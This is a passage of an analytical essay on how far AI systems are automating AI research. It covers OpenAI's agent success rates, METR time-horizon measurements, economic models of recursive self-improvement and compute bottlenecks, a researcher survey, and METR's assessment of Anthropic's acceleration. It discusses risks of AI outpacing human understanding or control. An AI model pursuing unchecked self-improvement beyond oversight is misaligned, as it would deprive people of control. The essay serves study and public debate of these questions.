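This is fast improvement, but a month after OpenAI announced an intern capable of tasks lasting a few days, its agents still failed or needed help on about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of one day. That is consistent with the announcement, because the definition of an intern allows for human direction. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

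The September charts leave out every task whose outcome the classifier found uncertain. If the classifier found 40 successes, 20 failures and 40 uncertain outcomes in a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, the chart would show a success rate of 67 per cent. The true rate could be anything from 40 per cent, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 80 per cent, if they all succeeded.

The uncertain tasks are unlikely to be a random sample. A researcher can quickly check whether a faster script works. But if an agent offers a plausible explanation for a model's poor reasoning and the researcher moves on, it may be weeks before anyone knows whether the explanation was right. The charts therefore probably describe the work that is easier to check, which is also the work least like open-ended research.

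The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. A steady rate could hide real improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, and a rising rate could exaggerate improvement if they stop delegating tasks the agents do badly.

### What the intern lacks

OpenAI sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output in every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and run monitoring increased notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the text the agents produced.

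That fraction alone is weak evidence about who makes the decisions. Someone can abandon a month-long project in one sentence, while the code for it may run to thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all the planning. OpenAI gives better evidence by stating directly that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. An AI researcher in Altman's sense would presumably have to take over at least some of the work of choosing problems and judging results.

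The planned AI researcher would also have to stay reliable for weeks. In a project of twenty steps, each dependent on the one before, an agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, with nobody to catch its mistakes, would complete all twenty correctly only about 36 per cent of the time. An agent that repairs its own errors would do better. At OpenAI, people still do much of this correcting, which may keep small early mistakes from ruining later work.

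### Time horizons

METR produces the best-known outside measure of how long a task an AI system can handle, called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a collection of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

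p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

Here *a* is higher for a more capable model, and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve crosses one half, where *a* = *b* log *t*. The 80 per cent horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but it didn't have an even chance on every task of about that length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours.

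The human times come from people new to the project, as a freelance contractor would be. Someone who already knows the code would be faster. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can check. METR acknowledges that agents do worse on messier work and when people judge the result as a whole.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he finds that tasks that take humans two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the earlier growth in time horizons required smaller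 gains in ability than METR's assumption implies. Outside that range the assumption roughly holds, so the finding casts much less doubt on the growth of recent models' horizons, which are far longer.

### METR's November findings

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update on the abilities that matter for AI research. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish is reported to double roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. If the trend continued until March 2028, the date of OpenAI's second goal, models would be finishing tasks that take a person about five months.

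METR also included tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse on these. In one, they designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. METR rates Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. Presumably a design can be competent even if METR wouldn't want to run it.

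The way models are trained plausibly explains the difference. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works best when a computer can check each attempt immediately. Developers can't reward a good choice of research direction in the same way, because its value may not become clear for a year. Models therefore tend to be best at tasks that a computer can score, and success on these tasks may be weak evidence of how well they can do the rest of research.

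Internal data that OpenAI reported in November show a similar difference, with its models doing worse on tasks set by its own employees than on the tidier tasks in METR's original collection. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time is 33 times shorter inside OpenAI than METR's trend would suggest for the same model. Faisal gives Naam's adjusted figure for OpenAI as 16 minutes.

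A factor of 33 probably overstates the difference in ability. Naam compared OpenAI's data with METR-style horizons that he had estimated from an index of benchmark scores, rather than with METR's own measurements. Real requests can also be impossible or lack information that the agent needs. If a fifth of them fail for such reasons, even a perfect agent cannot succeed more than 80 per cent of the time at any task length, and its measured 80 per cent horizon falls sharply. METR (2026) warns of the same problem in its own tests, where every model would appear to have a 99 per cent horizon of zero if 2 per cent of the tasks were broken. Still, how often agents fail on real requests, for whatever reason, matters to anyone planning to leave them unsupervised.

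### Why the abilities are getting harder to measure

As models improve, METR needs longer tasks to find their limits, and longer tasks are expensive. Timing five experts on a one-month task takes five months of paid work, compared with five hours for a one-hour task. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took people eight hours or more. When a model solves nearly all of the longest tasks, METR has few failures from which to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that collection. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates.

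Reliability is even harder to measure. METR calculates that measuring a 99 per cent time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them faulty. But an organisation that wants to leave an AI researcher alone for weeks needs to know about rare failures, and a 50 per cent horizon reveals little about them.

Most work that takes people months requires collaboration, while METR's tasks are self-contained. It is unclear whether a model with a time horizon of several months could do a job in which colleagues change the plan halfway through, and METR cautions against speculating about what such a horizon would mean.

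Tests of judgement avoid some of these problems but need expert scorers, who are slow and may disagree. METR has only a few such tasks, so it is hard to establish a trend. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has welcomed the move towards more creative tests, told *MIT Technology Review* that much more work is needed. A developer trying to decide whether its system has become an AI scientist therefore has good evidence about the abilities an assistant needs but little about those that would set a scientist apart.

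### OpenAI as its own examiner

Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The term "intern-level" is loose and the definition has no pass mark, so it is unclear what result would have counted as failure. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in appearing to meet its targets on time. Outsiders cannot inspect the tasks or check how often OpenAI's classifier was wrong. METR's November update doesn't independently check OpenAI's figures, because it covers publicly available models and the figures concern work inside the company.

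OpenAI says it published the data because democratic control of advanced AI depends on an informed public, and the public needs to know how AI is driving research inside the companies as well as about specific risks and incidents. It calls its measurements preliminary. It hopes to encourage other developers to disclose similar data and to help the field agree on measurement standards. It also thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

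The reports partly support this explanation. A company interested only in publicity could have left out how often people had to intervene, or the 25 per cent success rate on inference code. Naam uses OpenAI's figures to argue that AI is much less capable in practice than prominent forecasts suggest, and he credits the company with setting the standard for transparency.

OpenAI has been candid about its figures, but it has not defined what would count as success for the AI researcher. It could largely fix this before 2028 by stating now what the system must do, such as how many projects of what length it must complete, how often people may intervene and who will judge the results. More is at stake when OpenAI assesses itself against its self-improvement threshold, because the result determines which safeguards it must have in place.

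## The argument that automated AI research would speed itself up

An AI researcher of the kind OpenAI plans could start a loop of recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described this idea in 1965. He imagined a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Such a machine could design better ones, and Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

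In 2021 Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy coined the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI that could do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He argued that such AI could dramatically increase the pace of technological change, even if it did not surpass people at everything.

Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, built a growth model of the idea in 2023. In 2025, he and Daniel Eth considered software alone in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought. Software matters most in the short run because new chips take years to design and manufacture, while a company can use a better model for research almost immediately.

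Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that even fully automated research need not accelerate if each improvement is harder to find than the last. The important disagreement is about how strong the feedback is, because AI can improve AI without causing an explosion. Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve, for example, found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent, and nobody would expect an explosion from that. A short METR commentary by two of the same economists, also titled *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any such feedback, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

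### When growth speeds up

The usual model adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for whole economies. Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how much an AI system can do with a fixed amount of computing power, and let *R* be research effort. Then:

growth rate of *A* = *k* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

The constant *k* only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as *A* rises, which slows growth if the number of human researchers is fixed. AI companies have avoided this slowdown partly by hiring. OpenAI's staff, for example, has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022.

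Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* doubles too. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives:

growth rate of *A* = *k* · *A*^(λ−β)

Growth therefore speeds up only if λ/β is above 1. Economists call this ratio the returns to research, or *r*. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling of efficiency takes the same time. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) uses a simpler model in which capability improves at a rate proportional to its current level. This also produces exponential growth, at a rate that may be fast but stays constant.

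The result is sensitive to the values chosen. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. If β is 0.75 instead, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11 per cent longer than the last.

Even if *r* is above 1, dramatic change may not come soon. If each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the last, progress becomes ten times faster only after about 33 doublings, when software is ten billion times as efficient as at the start. Progress could easily reach physical limits first. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, the 33 doublings would take about five years. Chan, Winter and colleagues average published estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so that each doubling takes 24 per cent less time than the last. With these values, they get the same tenfold speed-up in about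 17 months, after which a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

Much of that speed comes from the high λ, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assumes that λ is at most 1. With the same ratio of λ to β but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years. The timing therefore depends on the individual values of λ and β, though most of the debate is about their ratio.

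### Estimates of the returns to research

The ratio *r* is easier to estimate than either exponent. When efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, the gain from extra effort must exactly offset the rising difficulty of ideas, so *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Both have grown for years, so in principle researchers can estimate *r* by measuring those two rates.

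In practice nobody has good measurements of either. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers in a field as a stand-in for effort. Tadepalli divided the growth in what a unit of computing can do when running a model by the growth in staff at leading AI companies, which gives about 1.33 doublings of efficiency a year for 1.24 doublings of staff. The table sets these results beside an estimate by Erdil and colleagues (2024) from computer chess and one that Davidson and Tom Houlden used in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

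| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. That range, for language models, is based on a count of papers on language processing and deep learning, which leaves out work from other fields. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on a technique inspired by computer vision. Counting the outside work could raise or lower *r*, depending on how fast those fields grew. Ho and Whitfill think academic effort probably grew more slowly than effort at AI companies,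 in which case the true returns would be higher.

These estimates could also be too high. They all come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, and some software improvements pay off only at large scale. The Transformer, for example, gives much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. A study that credits such gains to researchers alone will overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

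The measure of progress is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to 10-fold when all the software is included. Dividing these rates by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth would put *r* anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.7. Tadepalli finds that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve more of the uncertainty about an explosion than knowing everything else in the model combined.

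Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop already sustains itself, before full automation. They measure capabilities with an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. By their figures, gaining one point on the index takes software that is roughly 15 per cent more efficient. If *r* is about 1, as they assume, each point must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the loop to sustain itself. Reports of how much faster engineers work with AI suggest that the actual gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. On this rough calculation, the loop was not yet sustaining itself, although they think it has been getting stronger.

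Direct evidence of faster progress was mixed in the summer of 2026. IFP, an American think tank, reported that Anthropic's own benchmarking showed its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help with research. IFP also raises the possibility that full automation would only keep the present trend going. This could happen if ideas keep getting harder to find, because a company could then need a vastly larger workforce just to maintain its pace.

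### Whether computing power would be the bottleneck

The main objection is that ideas need testing. A million AI researchers might propose a million changes to a training method, but finding out which ones work would still require experiments on the same limited supply of chips, however good the proposals were.

Suppose that research effort depends equally on labour and computing power, so that doubling the labour alone multiplies effort by the square root of two. Because better software increases only the labour, the return to extra AI researchers falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the illustrative *r* falls from 1.2 to 0.6. Each doubling then takes about 15 per cent longer than the last.

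Real companies may depend on computing even more heavily. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes to computing power rather than people. In the same kind of model, this cuts *r* to a third, lowering even their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. The same data can therefore lead to opposite conclusions depending on whether the model includes experiments.

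However, the half-and-half model assumes that labour can always replace computing power at the same penalty. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If the price of labour rises by 1 per cent relative to computing, a company that minimises its costs increases its computing per worker by σ per cent. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for fully automated research with a fixed stock of chips:

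- If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing so well that the fixed chips stop mattering in the long run, and growth accelerates whenever the original *r* is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, the chips reduce *r* by their share of research effort, as in the half-and-half example.
- If σ is below 1, the chips put a ceiling on research effort. Growth could then accelerate indefinitely only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, in which case human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

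The estimate of σ uses wages, chip prices and staff numbers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought much more of it per researcher. When computing is measured simply as computing power, the estimated σ is 2.58, which suggests that labour and computing are good substitutes.

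Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption and supposed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. These experiments need more compute as the models grow. Better algorithms don't help, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and for frontier training runs in the same proportion. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless they can also run more experiments.

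Both numbers are weak evidence, because the pair had no yearly figures for how much computing went to research and assumed it was always a third of what went to training. For the second estimate, this means assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs.

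The underlying question is how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Researchers sometimes extrapolate from very small training runs already, and automated researchers might get better at it. They might also choose experiments more carefully, find bugs before a run starts, or make progress on problems that need little computing. But some methods will surely keep behaving differently at scale. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams and measuring how much each team discovers, which would be far more informative than another analysis of wages.

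A bottleneck that prevents an explosion can still allow a very large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson examines a case in which labour and computing are mild complements, with a σ of about 0.83. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. A commenter objected that the ratio of labour to computing had already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson agreed that this was a reason to think the bottleneck is even weaker, but he found the objection less persuasive if the scarce input is frontier-sized experiments.

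A temporary speed-up could matter so much because the new workforce could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day, and that a model uses about half a million on a research task lasting up to a day. If AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

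In the half-and-half case, where *r* is 0.6 and growth must eventually slow down, a more modest thousandfold increase in labour would at first make progress about eight times faster. Each doubling of efficiency would then take longer than the last, but progress would return to its original pace only after about 15 doublings, which together would take about as long as six had taken before. This is only an illustration, but the economists' question of whether growth accelerates for ever is a poor guide to whether the next two years would be manageable.

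The stock of chips would eventually grow too. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two effects: automated research in one sector can help the others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point where growth in the model becomes infinite. No real economy can reach infinite output, so the result is best read as a sign of how strongly the effects reinforce one another. It also depends on factories and power stations, which take longer to build than software.

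### Work that people still have to do

Full automation is a strong assumption. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, research would be only ten times faster, however good the AI became. Growth can keep accelerating only if people's share of the work keeps shrinking.

Tadepalli models this by separating two kinds of progress that *A* combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it produces on those tasks per unit of computing. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is doubtful, and many copies of a weak AI system may likewise be no substitute for a strong one. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, the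 same chips have to cover more tasks and the total supply of AI labour does not grow. An explosion needs both to improve, each with returns above 1, but it can happen even if people always do some of the tasks.

The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how the lengths of METR's tasks are distributed, each doubling would automate about 60 per cent of the work that previously only people could do. This gives returns of 3.45 for capability, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times and got an explosion in 49 per cent of the draws. Tadepalli says this share is not a probability, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and including it could only lower the share.

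Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws. This is surprising, since most public argument is about whether AI can do the hard parts of research. But the result depends on the assumption that a task's length determines how hard it is to automate. Choosing between two experiments may take a person ten minutes and still be beyond a model that can write code for a week. If enough of research consists of short decisions like this, time horizons are a poor measure of how quickly the human share is shrinking.

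AI may also speed up some parts of software development but not others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause growth spurts. If the code that runs a model already gets half the possible performance out of its chips, AI can at most double that performance, and further gains must come from elsewhere. Early acceleration may therefore come from problems that are easy to check and have little room left for improvement, which would make it a poor guide to later progress.

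### Training time and the wider economy

If every improvement had to wait for a full three-month training run, automated researchers would get only about four attempts a year at a better successor, no matter how fast they worked between runs.

Forethought replies that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both could become progressively shorter. Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training, without starting again. These replies are reasonable, but a company has to choose how to use each efficiency gain. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the company can halve the length of a run, train a better model in the original time, or do some of each. Chan, Winter and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much these workarounds could help.

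Another objection is that AI will take time to spread outside the laboratory. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become much better than people at finishing coding tasks and finding bugs, but he expects software development to remain largely subject to the same constraints.

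The reply is that the feedback loop runs inside a few companies whose engineers adopt new models first and have a strong incentive to reorganize their work around them. Slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals or law firms, would delay AI's effects on the economy without necessarily delaying AI research. But these companies face friction too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* lists the difficulty of fitting AI tools into real work among the factors that could dampen an acceleration.

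Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. Even if the reply is right, then, AI could become extraordinarily good at making AI more efficient while improving much more slowly at medicine or management, where the necessary data comes from slow and expensive experience. An outside observer might see little change in the economy while progress inside the companies was accelerating, so the lack of change is only weak evidence against an acceleration.

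AI companies pay for chips largely with outside investment, and investors expect customers eventually. If adoption of AI were slow enough to discourage investors, the supply of computing power would grow more slowly, and any bottleneck on research experiments would get worse.

### What AI researchers think

Twenty of 25 leading AI researchers interviewed in August and September 2025 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, according to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics.

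Those twenty did not necessarily expect an explosion. Researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth in sixteen interviews, and eleven mentioned computing power as a constraint, more than twice as many as mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of these fifteen thought generating ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad ones would be hard. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the premise that AI could improve itself recursively.

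Participants worried mostly that faster progress would make other dangers worse. In eighteen interviews, they described automated research as a risk that amplifies the rest. One participant said, "It just speeds up other threat models." In seventeen interviews, they raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. In six, they mentioned the concentration of power in the first company or country to automate AI research.

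Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff said they had repeatedly seen earlier objections fail, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss such scenarios. Academics said their culture rewards scepticism, and that talking about an intelligence explosion could make someone look like a crank. Academics have reason to discount the companies' view because people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to work there, and because the companies gain from impressing investors. Company researchers can reply that academics have less contact with the newest systems.

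The sample is too small and selective to show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and recruited others for their publications on the subject. One author coded the themes alone, and an AI model classified the participants' positions. The interviews also predate the research systems of 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

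The participants disagreed about red lines, meaning limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. Several pointed out that a precise limit, such as a benchmark score, is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger, while a limit on "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is very hard to check. Almost all favoured more transparency about what happens inside the companies. The growth models also depend on this transparency, because only the companies know how they divide their spending between researchers, experiments and AI labour, and how quickly their software is improving.

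## METR's measurement of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of this information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubled pace as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company had already crossed an early warning level in July.

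### What METR examined

A small METR team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It also saw employee surveys (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

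METR worked from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The scores for those models therefore came from Anthropic.

For each unreleased model, METR learned the date when most Anthropic employees got access to it. Outsiders who know only public launch dates see a model's abilities late, or never if the company doesn't release it. The internal dates let METR put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

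### How a steeper line becomes a speed-up

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks, which lets researchers compare models over several years even though a benchmark that challenges the newest models would have been far too hard for the oldest.

METR calculated the speed-up by dividing the rate at which Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 by their rate of improvement from March 2024 to October 2025. The ratio was 1.9, as it would be if the models had gained 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 in the later one. By this measure, a year at the newer rate would bring roughly as much progress as two years at the earlier rate.

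| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team, using the redacted evidence as well | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

The confidence interval excludes 1, which would mean no speed-up, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. The index has no natural unit. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than it assumes, recent models have improved more than their scores suggest, and if they are closer together, recent models have improved less. Brinsa reports that changing the assumption about how difficulty is distributed gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the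 data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of tasks hard enough to tell its newest models apart.

Anthropic's unreleased models suggest that its acceleration was more than a single jump. The public models alone could also fit one big advance with the Mythos models and otherwise the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9. He thinks the internal models rule out a one-time jump, while METR concludes more cautiously that they make a lasting change more plausible.

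The choice of baseline matters too. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster. But the baseline period was not slow by the standards of the whole field. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index, from any developer, began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, almost exactly when METR's baseline begins.

The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR offers two explanations for why the estimate falls when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration is an error. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and a reader who has only that evidence might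 reasonably settle on a number below 2.

### How much of it is due to AI

A steeper slope can have causes other than automated research. The pace of AI progress nearly doubled in 2024, when AI systems were doing little AI research. That acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering, and Epoch AI also links it to more reinforcement learning.

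METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the new acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic had said it could trace the advances it identified behind its first Mythos model to human research. But METR guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could be right, since new staff also use the agents, which makes any division of credit between hiring and AI partly arbitrary.

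In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times from the doubled pace and the 80 per cent. The figure surprised them. Less than three months earlier, they had forecast less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with the most aggressive version of their model.

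AI mostly produced this acceleration by helping people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right about the cause, AI research assistants can roughly double the pace of progress before any AI scientist exists, and a company that waits for full autonomy before adding precautions will add them after the acceleration has started.

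### What readers cannot check

Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration.

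Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but economists who suspect that experiments are the bottleneck cannot find out how METR reached this conclusion. This gap is serious because the debate about an intelligence explosion depends largely on whether computing power would hold automated research back.

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them on similar grounds. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, writing that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

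This defence is partly convincing. A detailed account of which uses of AI save the most research time would help competitors copy them, which could speed up AI progress when the study is meant to assess whether that progress is too fast. But withholding these details also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, so the company would have a strong interest in secrecy even if publication carried no danger. METR acknowledges that it has an interest too, because it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

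METR disclosed two other problems with the process. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and received an offer. That person declined the offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

The assessment has already changed important forecasts. Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest single influence on their new view of when AI will be so good at research that a company would prefer it to its entire human research staff. They now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Several of their simpler calculations, such as extending recent trends in automation, give similar dates. Still, much of the change in their forecast depends on trusting METR's judgement of evidence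 that almost nobody else has seen.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her inference has three steps.

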